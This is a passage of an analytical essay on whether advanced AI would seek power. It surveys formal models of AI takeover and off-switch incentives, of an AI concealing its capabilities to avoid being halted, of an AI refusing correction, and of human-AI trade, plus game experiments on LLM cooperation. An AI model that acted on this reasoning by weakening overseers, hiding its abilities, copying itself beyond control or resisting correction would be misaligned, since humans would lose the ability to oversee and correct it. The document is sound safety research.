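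The exception is a chance at near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would find this attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. But if many agents are powerful and none can hope to dominate, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what they do.

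More power for one agent need not mean less for another. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would defer to any friend who asked for something else, so each has complete control over the order. People become at least partly rivals for power when they want different things and will not defer, as when one agent wants machines that another refuses to give up. Even then, the first agent might gain control of the machines by paying for them. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also have reason to disempower others.

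### Work, trade and law

Matthew Barnett argued that a paperclip-making AI with roughly human power would do better to buy resources than to steal them. He points out that even very ambitious people mostly acquire resources by working, trading, compromising and using the law. Wanting more of something is therefore not in itself a reason to take it by force.

Clark supports this by comparing the AI to an employee, a company or a government contractor. Somebody else can override their goals too, yet they hardly ever try to remove the people above them. They would probably be caught and severely punished, they would have little chance of success, and they depend on those people for almost everything.

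The obvious reply is that these facts hold among people of roughly equal power. No employee is stronger than the police and the courts. An AI that could evade detection, resist punishment and supply its own needs would have much less reason to obey the law, and might break it even if lawful trade made it rich. Barnett's examples are good evidence about AI systems that remain comparable in power to people, but they don't show what an agent would do if the law no longer constrained it.

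The comparison also shows that an AI could escape control without using force. Companies rarely overthrow governments, but they lobby, withhold information and try to become too important to fail. Clark expects an AI in a similar position to use similar methods. Some of these would leave everyone better off, as when a company becomes important by making something people need. Others would weaken the people meant to supervise the AI.

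### When an attempt is worth making

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a framework in 2024 for deciding when an AI would have reason to seize power. It compares an attempted takeover with the best the AI could do without one. If success is worth *W* to the AI, failure *F* and its best peaceful alternative *B*, an attempt with probability of success *p* has the higher expected value when

p > (B − F) / (W − F).

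Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0. If the AI can get 20 peacefully, it has reason to attempt a takeover when its chance of success exceeds 20 per cent, but if it can get 90 peacefully, the chance must exceed 90 per cent. An attempt therefore becomes less worthwhile as the peaceful alternative improves or as failure becomes more likely.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AI takeover relies heavily on the assumption that takeover will be very easy. An AI that is 99 per cent certain to succeed has reason to try even if it could peacefully get 98 per cent of what takeover would give it, so it needs hardly any ambition. With only a 50 per cent chance of success, it does better to refrain whenever it could peacefully get more than half.

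Ease also matters for an AI that objects to certain methods. An AI that refuses to kill will not take over if every way of doing so requires killing people, but it might if it has many routes to power and finds one it does not object to. Carlsmith's framework thus explains why instrumental convergence can look compelling for an agent that could defeat humanity at will, and much less so for one that would have to take a serious risk. It does not settle which kind of agent developers will build.

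### Whether to remove the off switch

Clark argues that human control creates an expected loss for any AI that needs time to achieve its goal, whether the goal is good or bad. If humans will override the AI with probability *v*, and it expects to lose *L* when they do, its expected loss is *d* = *vL*. The argument applies only when the AI regards intervention as pure interference that offers no useful information or correction. Clark admits that the claim is almost true by definition under that condition. The harder question is how the AI should respond to the expected loss.

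It could comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge or remove their control. Clark compares each of the other responses with compliance, using

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d).

Here *q* is the chance that the response works, Δ is what the AI then gains, and *c* is what it spends on the attempt. With probability *p* the attempt provokes an intervention that makes the AI lose *d*′. If the response is to remove humanity, Δ is *d* − *S*, because the AI also loses *S*, the value of everything people supply, such as electricity, repairs and new hardware.

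Suppose an AI would achieve 100 units of value if nobody could override it. There is a 10 per cent chance that humans will override it, which would reduce that value by 50, so the expected loss *d* is 5 and compliance is worth 95. If what humans supply is worth 20 to the AI, removing humanity would leave it with only 80, which is 15 less than it would get by complying, even if removal took no resources and was certain to succeed.

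Now suppose the AI has automated its suppliers, so that human help is worth only 1. Successful removal would leave it with 99. If failure would leave it with nothing, it would still need about a 96 per cent chance of success before removal was better than compliance. But if humans had a 50 per cent chance of overriding it, and it would lose everything if they did, compliance would be worth only 50, and a chance of about 51 per cent would be enough. On these figures, people who are quick to use the switch give the AI a stronger reason to attack the switch, although they may also have better reasons to distrust the AI.

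Quieter methods may be better for the AI than either course. In the 10 per cent case, if spending 1 on becoming indispensable halved the chance of an override, the AI would expect 96.5. Removal would be better only if it were more than about 97 per cent likely to succeed. The AI might also copy itself to computers that humans do not control. That would make the switch useless without an open attack, but the AI would then have to supply its own power and hardware.

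So removing human control is not always better for an AI than living with it, and Clark says that the argument is "silent on which response wins". This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because most of what people supply comes from humanity at large, and an AI that only locked out its few overseers would lose little of it. The comparison also covers only a single decision. An AI might comply while it learned to do without human suppliers and weakened its overseers, then remove the overseers once it could do so with little loss or risk.

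The incentive can reverse if an AI is unsure what it should do. Clark discusses the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the AI treats human intervention as evidence about its true goal. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 by that goal, and the humans know which. If the AI disables the switch and acts, it expects −5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by doing nothing. If it leaves the switch alone, the humans will stop the action only when it is bad, so the AI expects 5.

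The result depends on the AI being realistic about its own uncertainty and on people being good enough judges. If the AI could get the same information another way, it might disable the switch, get the information and then decide. An AI that is certain of its goal can also value oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes in pursuing that goal. But a more competent AI will expect them to catch fewer mistakes, so this reason to keep the switch weakens as the AI becomes better able to remove it.

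## Whether a much stronger AI would still gain from trading with humans

An AI might lose little by locking out its few overseers, but it would find it harder to do without everyone else, because people mine the metals, make the chips and generate the electricity it depends on. If it continues to need their work, it has a reason to keep them alive and productive even when none of them can resist it.

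Two recent formal models disagree about how far the gains from trade would protect people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that an AI far stronger than humans would plunder them only under narrow conditions, even if it cared nothing for them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that once an AI neither needs people nor has much to fear from them, people will stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI cares about them.

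### From sanctions to taxes

Thompson, an economist, imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson works through four cases, weakening the humans' position each time.

In the mildest case, a government can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or capping its electricity. The threat deters the AI only if the government would carry it out. Suppose the AI gets 5 by trading, 10 by stealing if it goes unpunished, and −3 by stealing if it is punished. If people would lose 10 by putting up with the theft and 4 by punishing it, the government will punish, so the AI trades. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, the government will put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

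In the next case, no government can punish the AI, but rival AIs of equal strength operate nearby, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The local AI then has reason to skim little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This competition protects people only if they can move and the rivals would take less from them. He accepts that the rivals might collude instead.

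In the third case, a single AI dominates and humans have nowhere to flee. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why an autocrat may not take everything. A ruler who expects to go on taking from the same people has an "encompassing interest" in how much they produce. Suppose they would produce 20 units untaxed, and that output would fall steadily as the tax rate rose, reaching zero at 100 per cent. A rate of 50 per cent halves output to 10 and brings the ruler 5, the most any rate can bring. A ruler who wants only revenue stops there, and people keep 5, compared with the 20 they would have had untaxed.

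In the model, the AI gets *S* in the first period if it steals everything, but only *s* in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce less. If it taxes them, it gets *T* in every period. Taxing is worth T / (1 − δ) and stealing is worth S + δs / (1 − δ), where δ is the AI's discount factor. Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good when

T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs,

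which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the later income that the AI loses by stealing, discounted by one period, and the right side is its immediate gain. The condition has the same form as the condition for peace in the raiding game. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI taxes when its discount factor is at least 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 28.

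Thompson expects an advanced AI to pass this test easily. It can keep backups of itself, so it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He warns against a proposal to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals, because a powerful AI that ignored the future would have more reason to steal. He also thinks a patient AI might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax schedule, so that people would invest and produce more for it to tax.

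These results depend on *s*, the AI's income after it has ruined people. If *s* rises from 2 to 5, the lowest discount factor that supports taxing rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the AI can earn 7 a period without people, perhaps because robots run the zinc mines, the condition becomes δ ≥ 4/3, which no discount factor can meet. At a discount factor of 0.9, stealing is then worth 73, while taxing is still worth 60. A more patient AI now gains more from stealing than a less patient one, so patience works against people, as it did against the holder when a single raid could remove it for good. Thompson rules this out by assuming that *T* always exceeds *s*. His model therefore shows how an AI that needs human work would behave, but not that a much stronger AI would need it.

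### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future tax income to protect. He adapts economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay first and wait for people to produce it.

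Whether the AI pays people in advance for zinc depends on what else it could do. Suppose the zinc would be worth 6 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and ignoring people would be worth 4. The AI pays in advance if a delayed payoff is worth at least two-thirds as much to it as an immediate one. Otherwise it ignores people and leaves them to live at subsistence level.

Thompson says that people's welfare worsens from each case to the next, but by his own payoffs they do better here than under the autocrat, because they receive the full gains from selling zinc instead of paying a tax. They do better because the rules have changed. Under the autocrat they have no choices, but here they can withhold their work, and the AI can trade with them, steal from them or ignore them but cannot threaten them. In reality, an AI that could seize the zinc could probably also threaten to cut off a town's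 water unless the town produced more. People could then refuse to produce more only if they could endure the AI's retaliation.

In his conclusion, Thompson treats enslavement as another form of the autocrat's rule. A patient AI would feed its slaves, and might give them health care and education, if this increased what it could extract from them. He sees this as protection against gratuitous cruelty, but it covers only what makes people more productive, so it would not extend to anyone too old or ill to work.

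His claim that catastrophe is not inevitable is therefore weaker than it may sound. He concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But he counts people as avoiding catastrophe even if the AI taxes or enslaves them for ever, which leaves them worse off than in the no-interaction baseline, where the AI does not exist.

### Rights to trade

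None of Thompson's cases requires the AI to have legal rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes protecting humans by giving AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. The proposal concerns AI of "moderate" power, which has some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk by fighting.

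Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals match the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would match by 80 per cent, the company has good reason to replace it, and the police and courts will support the company if the AI resists. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

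They reject several remedies that seem simpler. Threatening the AI with punishment adds nothing if it already expects its owner to delete it. A right not to be shut down is hard to promise credibly, because humans would give up something by respecting it and get little in return. Humans and AI could sign a contract not to attack each other, but if either side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it.

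Courts can enforce smaller contracts, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, then make another exchange. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Trade can continue only while both sides survive, so each has a reason not to destroy the other.

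This calculation gives future gains the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only if the discount factor from one exchange to the next is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trading for ever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.999) = 3,000, so no number of exchanges makes peace the better choice. Frequent trade can solve this. An AI that values next year's gains at 95 per cent of this year's expects about 58,500 from trading for ever if it makes a thousand exchanges a year, but only about 590 if it makes ten.

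The comparison also assumes that 5,000 is everything the attacker will ever gain. If an AI could use what it captured to earn a further 3 in the time each exchange would have taken, the total from trade would never catch up with the total from attacking. Thompson's model has the same weakness, since ruining people becomes attractive once the AI earns enough without them.

Rights do not remove the danger of a pre-emptive attack either. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trying to trade, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peace. Cooperation is the best choice only for a side that expects the other to cooperate too, so it is not the dominant strategy Salib and Goldstein describe it as becoming. Their proposal does make peace possible where the original game ruled it out, which would be an improvement if both sides could come to trust the courts.

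Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the most powerful AI systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by attacking them, so their proposal does not cover such systems. But they think that even a superintelligent AI might need people for longer than most expect. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, propose that humans offer advanced AI surprise and creativity as incentives to cooperate. Some AI systems might value these, but a few thousand people could provide enough of them, and the AI would not have to treat the rest well.

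### How much an AI would pay for human work

Mohseni treats the AI's need for people as a variable. His model divides one unit of resources between humans, who get a share *x*, and an AI, which gets the rest. The AI's capability, κ, is how much it can achieve with all the resources when it is fully productive. Full productivity requires people to have enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Without their contribution, the AI achieves only a fraction θ as much. This fraction measures the AI's independence and ranges from 0, if it can do nothing without people, to 1, if it does just as well without them.

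Suppose an AI with capability κ = 100 can achieve 100 with people's help and a fraction θ = 0.7 of that, or 70, alone. If people receive a share *x*, the AI keeps 100(1 − *x*), so it does better working with them as long as *x* is below 0.3. If θ is 0.9, *x* must be below 0.1. In general, the AI gains from working with people when their share is below 1 − θ. This limit doesn't depend on κ, because greater capability increases what the AI achieves with people and alone in the same proportion.

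Mohseni then asks how large a share people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI, when they had all the resources but could do less with them. If AI makes resources *m* times as productive in human hands, his formula for human welfare is

1 − e^(−mx).

Before AI, *m* and *x* were both 1, which gives about 0.63. If *m* rises to 5, people reach 0.63 with a share of only 0.2. If human work can continue on a share of 0.2 or less, an AI that doesn't care about people might still give them 0.2, but only while its independence is below 0.8. Above 0.8, no bargain leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other.

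Even below that point, where the AI's independence is low enough to make a good bargain possible, people may lack the bargaining power to get one. Suppose a share of 0.05 is enough to keep them working. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and people would get even less by refusing, it will give them little more than 0.05. Their welfare is then about 0.22, roughly a third of what it was before AI, even though the AI may depend on them for most of what it achieves.

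Mohseni computes a wide range of cases and finds that a mutually beneficial bargain exists in 62 per cent of them, but that people get one from an indifferent AI in only 37 per cent. The difference comes from the AI's bargaining power. These figures depend on the ranges he chose for the model's quantities, so they are not probabilities.

People can also protect themselves by making a breakdown in bargaining costly for the AI. Mohseni calls this cost γ and measures it as a fraction of κ. An indifferent AI will accept a share for humans only if

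x < 1 − θ + γ.

At a θ of 0.9 and a γ of 0.15, the AI would give people up to 0.25 instead of 0.1, and they need 0.2. But the AI would do better if people did not exist, so Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, the biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. The AI's reason for sharing resembles the prudential case for restraint. The protection also weakens as AI improves. If people can destroy 15 units of output, γ is 0.15 when κ is 100 but only 0.015 when κ is 1,000.

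### When only alignment is left

Suppose θ reaches 1 and people can impose no cost on the AI. An indifferent AI then loses by leaving them anything, and they depend entirely on how much it cares about them. Mohseni calls this degree of care α, the AI's alignment. The AI maximises

(1 − α) × what it achieves for its own goal + α × human welfare.

At a κ of 10, leaving people a share of 0.2 means giving up 2 units of the AI's own goal to provide 0.63 of human welfare. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if 0.63α is greater than 2(1 − α), which requires an α above 0.76. At a κ of 1,000, it has to give up 200 units for the same human welfare, and α has to exceed 0.997. In general, if people need a share *h*, the minimum is

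α = κh / (κh + 0.63).

This minimum applies whatever the bargaining power of the two sides. The exact figures matter less than how they rise with capability, because α depends on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goal. Mohseni accepts this and bases his main claim on the trend, in which the required alignment approaches 1 whatever the units. The trend depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as its capability grows, each extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it relative to what the unit is worth to people.

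Training can also teach an AI to care about something that only roughly tracks human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. Its effective alignment in the bargain is then lower than it appears. If an AI has an α of 0.9 but only half of the measure it cares about reflects welfare, it bargains like an AI with an α of about 0.82.

### Stopping in time

People might avoid this situation by halting AI development while the AI still needs them. Mohseni adds a second period to his model, in which the AI will be more capable and more independent. Before that period begins, people can halt the transition and keep their current bargain, and they do so if they expect the next one to give them less. Halting can leave both sides worse off than continuing on fair terms would, but the AI would struggle to promise such terms credibly.

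Partial alignment can make such wasteful halts more common. In Mohseni's example, κ rises from 2 to 100, and the cases differ in how independent the AI becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. People halt wastefully in 65 per cent of these cases if the AI is indifferent to them, but in 86 per cent if α is 0.8. An AI that cares that much gives people everything while its capability is low, so they have more to lose when its capability grows. The figure falls to 43 per cent at an α of 0.99 and reaches zero only at about 0.998.

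To halt an AI in time, people have to know how capable it is. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that one such AI values continuing at 10, loses 2 by hiding its ability and has a 30 per cent chance of being caught. It expects 0 from honesty and 5 from concealment (70 per cent of 10, minus 2), so it hides its ability. An AI that cares about people has the same incentive if it wants to continue, so Mohseni concludes that concealment would not be evidence of misalignment. This result requires highly capable AIs to be fairly rare, because if they were common enough, people would halt even those that appeared weak.

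He recommends that the decision to halt AI not depend on capability alone, and that people build ways to bind AI to future terms while they can still halt it. Both recommendations follow from the model. But these ways of binding an AI must still work later, when the AI may be able to outthink whoever enforces the terms.

### Which AI systems spread, and which people gain

So far the AI has been a single agent with a fixed degree of care for people. But developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and Mohseni examines what happens if the versions that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose an aligned version leaves people 20 per cent of its resources and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned versions and confiscate 30 per cent of their resources, misaligned versions lose 15 per cent on average. They still keep more than aligned versions, so they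 displace them. If the monitors instead confiscate 50 per cent from those they catch, the average loss is 25 per cent and misaligned versions die out.

This changes if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. As misaligned versions spread, fewer monitors do their job. With a 50 per cent chance of detection at the start and confiscation of half, misaligned versions take over if they make up more than a fifth of the population. Below that share, aligned versions recover. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

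Mohseni's result depends on resources determining which versions of an AI spread. Farmers breed gentle cattle even if fiercer ones would do better in the wild, and developers can choose to copy only AI systems that treat people well. Mohseni counts such choices as sanctions, so his result allows for misaligned AI to lose, provided developers keep detecting and rejecting it. This is harder if capable systems hide what they can do.

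People also differ in bargaining power. Suppose an AI needs electricity and any one of ten identical towns could supply all of it. If one town asks for a high price, the AI buys from another that asks for less. The towns undercut one another until the town that makes the sale is no better off than it would be without a deal, however badly the AI needs electricity. They could avoid this by bargaining together. A group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, already has no competitors to undercut it.

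Mohseni gives the example of an elite that makes up 5 per cent of the population and controls what the AI needs. The elite stays as well off as before AI without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. To stay as well off as they were, everyone else needs an AI with an α of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The gap is this large because he assumes that the others have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the elite in both respects, they too would need no alignment at a θ of 0.5. The example still shows why the AI's dependence on some humans may not protect most of them, since people could be better off on average than before AI even if most were worse off.

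Thompson expects rival AIs to treat people better in order to attract them. Mohseni agrees that competition raises people's share, but only up to 1 − θ, the most their cooperation is worth to an AI. If θ is 0.95, no AI will bid more than 0.05, however many rivals it has.

### Does the AI go on needing people?

Thompson and Mohseni agree more than their conclusions suggest. Neither thinks superior strength alone would make an AI destroy people whose work it needs, and neither expects an indifferent AI to give those people more than it has to. But they use different standards of success. Thompson asks whether people escape ruin, while Mohseni asks whether people are better off than before AI.

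The table applies Mohseni's formulas to an indifferent AI that people cannot hurt. It assumes, as before, that people need a share of 0.05 to keep working and 0.2 to match their earlier welfare of 0.63.

| Independence (θ) | Largest share the AI would give | Human welfare at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.97 | 0 | Whatever people can keep without a deal |

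At 0.5, people can be better off than before. At 0.9, the AI still gains by keeping them at work, but they are worse off even on the best terms it would accept. They are then in much the same position as the subjects of Thompson's autocrat. Above 0.95, the AI does better without them. Thompson assumes AI never reaches this point and Mohseni assumes it eventually will, but neither model provides evidence for its assumption.

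Mohseni identifies two developments that would end the dependence: AI able to do all the work people do, and robots able to run the whole supply chain for computing. He also allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end. Biology offers examples of both outcomes. Most complex cells still contain mitochondria, which were once free-living organisms, because the cells need the work mitochondria do. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the essential work.

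The usual reason for expecting the dependence to last is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Thompson relies on it, as do Salib and Goldstein. Suppose one of an AI's computers can produce 100 proofs or carry out 20 repairs a day, while a person can produce one proof or carry out four repairs. A repair takes the computer as long as five proofs, but takes the person only a quarter as long as one proof. If the AI pays two proofs' worth for each repair, the person earns the equivalent of eight proofs a day, and the AI saves computing time worth 20 proofs, for a net gain of 12.

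This calculation takes the person's existence for granted. People need land, food and energy, which an AI could use for something else. Suppose the resources that support this person could instead run a small computer that produces 10 proofs a day. The AI still does better by hiring the person, because a day of repairs saves it 20 proofs. If better chips raise the computer's output to 30, the AI does better by using the resources itself, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in repairs. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose defence of this argument Mohseni discusses, makes a similar exception. Smith thinks people may keep well-paid jobs because the amount of AI is limited, but notes that starving them could be advantageous if the energy they use could produce more computing.

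Something like this happened to working horses. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the land and feed needed to keep them. Unlike horses, people own land and can defend it in court, so comparative advantage protects them better when property rights are secure.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2009 that people could live on income from what they own, without selling their labour, as long as humans and AI accept the same law. Mohseni replies that once people have no leverage of their own, something else has to enforce that law, either another AI that cares about them or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. AI systems that trade with one another might enforce property rights for their own benefit, but they could do so without extending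 them to people.

### Whether an independent AI would leave people alone

An AI that does not need people might still be able to support them with a small share of resources. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people would need only 1% of them to be as well off as they were before AI. An indifferent AI would not give up even 1%, but needing so little matters a great deal if the AI cares about people at all. If human productivity rose as fast as κ, the α that people need from an independent AI with all the bargaining power would stay at about 0.73 instead of approaching 1. Mohseni doubts that productivity can keep pace forever, because there is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need.

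The required alignment is also lower if the AI's goal has a limit. Mohseni considers cases where the AI is highly independent and has most of the bargaining power, and where people would lose heavily if bargaining failed. In these cases, the median required α is 0.984 when the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability and 0.511 when it does not. An AI that wanted a fixed number of paperclips might stop taking resources once it had made them, unless it kept using more to check its count.

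Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, goes further and holds that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This is true of harms that depend on using people. An AI has no reason to tax or enslave people whose work it does not want, so Thompson's autocrat would lose interest in its subjects as it became independent. If the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they would be no worse off than if it did not exist. Mohseni accepts this, and his model predicts only that exchange between people and AI will end in that case, not that people will suffer.

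The claim is much weaker for harms that come from competing with people or ignoring them. An independent AI that wants more electricity has a reason to take over a power station whether or not it needs the people who use it. It could also harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for energy and land until they could no longer afford enough. It might pollute their air or water because it had no reason not to. Thompson suggests that people could pay such an AI to cause less damage. But a self-sufficient AI may want nothing that people make, and if they own something else it wants, it may be strong enough to take it.

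People's ability to hurt the AI may lead it to give them more, as γ does in Mohseni's model, but it may also give the AI a reason to disarm them first. Barnett's claim is therefore most plausible for an AI that has a limited goal, can satisfy it without using what people need, and has nothing to fear from them.

Even such an AI might refuse to let people correct it. Mohseni assumes that people value control over AI as well as their own consumption, and that no increase in consumption would make up for losing all control. An AI with a limited goal could easily provide the consumption, but it would lose part of what it wants if people changed its goal. Suppose control accounts for a quarter of people's welfare and they would use full control to correct the AI half the time. If the AI can otherwise achieve its goal completely and has all the bargaining power, it will accept their control only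 if its α is at least 0.67. If they would certainly correct it, the minimum rises to 0.8. An AI that did not care enough could leave people rich and safe while preventing them from ever having a say in what it did.

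## How current AI systems respond when others resist them

Researchers can observe how current AI systems treat people who stand in their way, whereas theorists have to assume how a far stronger AI would. Most experiments use large language models, which developers train first to continue human text and then to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The researchers explain the rules of a game to a model, tell it what the other players have done, and record its move. Because game theorists know which moves serve a player best, researchers can measure how closely a model's choices match instrumental rationality. Nothing real is at stake in these games, so the few incidents outside the laboratory are an important check on the results.

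### Partners who reciprocate and partners who extort

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds. Each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets 2. Each model played 180 games against scripted partners. Half the partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and forgiving some defections. The other half were extortionists, which cooperated just often enough to make it worth a player's while to go on cooperating, and never let the player come out ahead.

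The models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and in 18 per cent with extortionists. The second figure is more surprising, because the extortionists were scripts that could not change, and giving in to such a partner earns more than resisting it. Suppose an extortionist arranges its moves so that its average score exceeds 3 by twice as much as its partner's does. A partner that always cooperates then averages 4.25 points a round and the extortionist 5.5, while a partner that always defects gets only about 3. In one game, Claude explained that it was defecting to show that it would not tolerate exploitation and to give its partner a reason to cooperate again. This reasoning makes sense against a partner that can learn. It also resembles the disposition to ignore threats in Parfit's desert island example, which protects an agent only if the other side notices it.

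The last round tests self-interest more directly, because nobody can punish a defection in it. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, giving up 2 points whenever its partner cooperated too. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the researchers had told it that its partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more often with partners whose pictures showed friendly emotions.

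In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found a similar split among 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, although it had done so more than half the time in the round before. This is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3's loyalty to reputable partners in the other experiment. The two experiments used different opponents, and de Melo and colleagues presented their game as a story about choosing projects, so the same family of models may treat a last round differently depending on how it is presented.

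Over all rounds, Affonso's models cooperated between 1.5 per cent of the time (GPT-5 Nano) and 71.5 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). The gap is probably exaggerated, because GPT-5 Nano played against other models as well as fixed strategies, while Opus played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. The trials that Affonso lists for the two parts of the study add up to about 57,900, not the 51,906 he reports. But the models differed much less in strategic skill than in cooperation, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or ability to reason. On a small scale, this is what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis, since models with similar skill in choosing means treated others very differently.

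### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

In 2025, two experiments suggested that models cooperate less when they reason at length before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game with four players. Each player either keeps its money or puts it into a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among all four. A contributor gets back only half of what it puts in, so each player does better by keeping its money, whatever the others do. But all four do better if everybody contributes than if nobody does. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single games, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. Google's models contributed 100 times without extended reasoning and twice with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, contributing 99 times without extended reasoning and 93 times with it.

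These comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with other differences between models, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed only 33 per cent of the time. This is better evidence of reasoning's effect, but GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one trial the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Reasoning may therefore have given the model a selfish goal as well as helping it choose the means.

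When the game lasted ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players it exploited, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game that let them enforce cooperation. Each copy started a round with 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Average contributions ranged from 5.4 to 12.6 tokens for reasoning models and from 13.7 to 18.7 for the others.

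In the same experiment, however, the reasoning model o3-mini cooperated more when it reasoned more, contributing 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting, 11.1 at the medium and 12.6 at the high. At the high setting, it also used punishment much more. Each punishment token takes three tokens from its target, and the players ended up with about 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

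Newer models no longer divide clearly into generous and calculating ones. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six recent models play several one-shot dilemmas, and all six defected throughout, with or without reasoning. Defecting is the right choice for a player that cares only about its own score. A better test of instrumental rationality is whether a model starts to cooperate when cooperation serves its interests.

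Tewolde and colleagues tested this by changing the rules of a prisoner's dilemma. In their game, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. In one version, the players can sign a contract, which might require a lone defector to give the other player 2. Each player would then get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. In another version, each player can hand its choice to a mediator, which might cooperate if both have done so and defect otherwise. Handing over the choice is then safe, because the mediator won't cooperate with a player who hasn't done the same.

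Contracts and mediators restored cooperation best, and the models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest. Repeating the game worked far less well when partners kept changing. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, cooperation became more common under the new rules. These results are the clearest evidence that current models can treat cooperation as a means to an end. But they depend on a game that enforces every contract automatically, and humans would struggle to get that guarantee from a much stronger AI.

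In long games, models often fail to protect their own interests. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They told the models to aim for long-term rewards, and that after each round there was, for instance, a 99 per cent chance of another. That is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99, and the raiding game needed only 0.5 to make restraint worthwhile. Even so, in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models were shown more past rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds when shown the last two rounds, and in 21 per cent when shown the last 80.

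This left the players worse off. In one game, the average reward of Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 8.59 to 5.19 as its record of past play grew. Cooperation largely returned when Liu and colleagues replaced that record with an invented history of cooperation of the same length, so the problem was the record's content rather than its length. According to their summary, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that models often become unforgiving after a defection.

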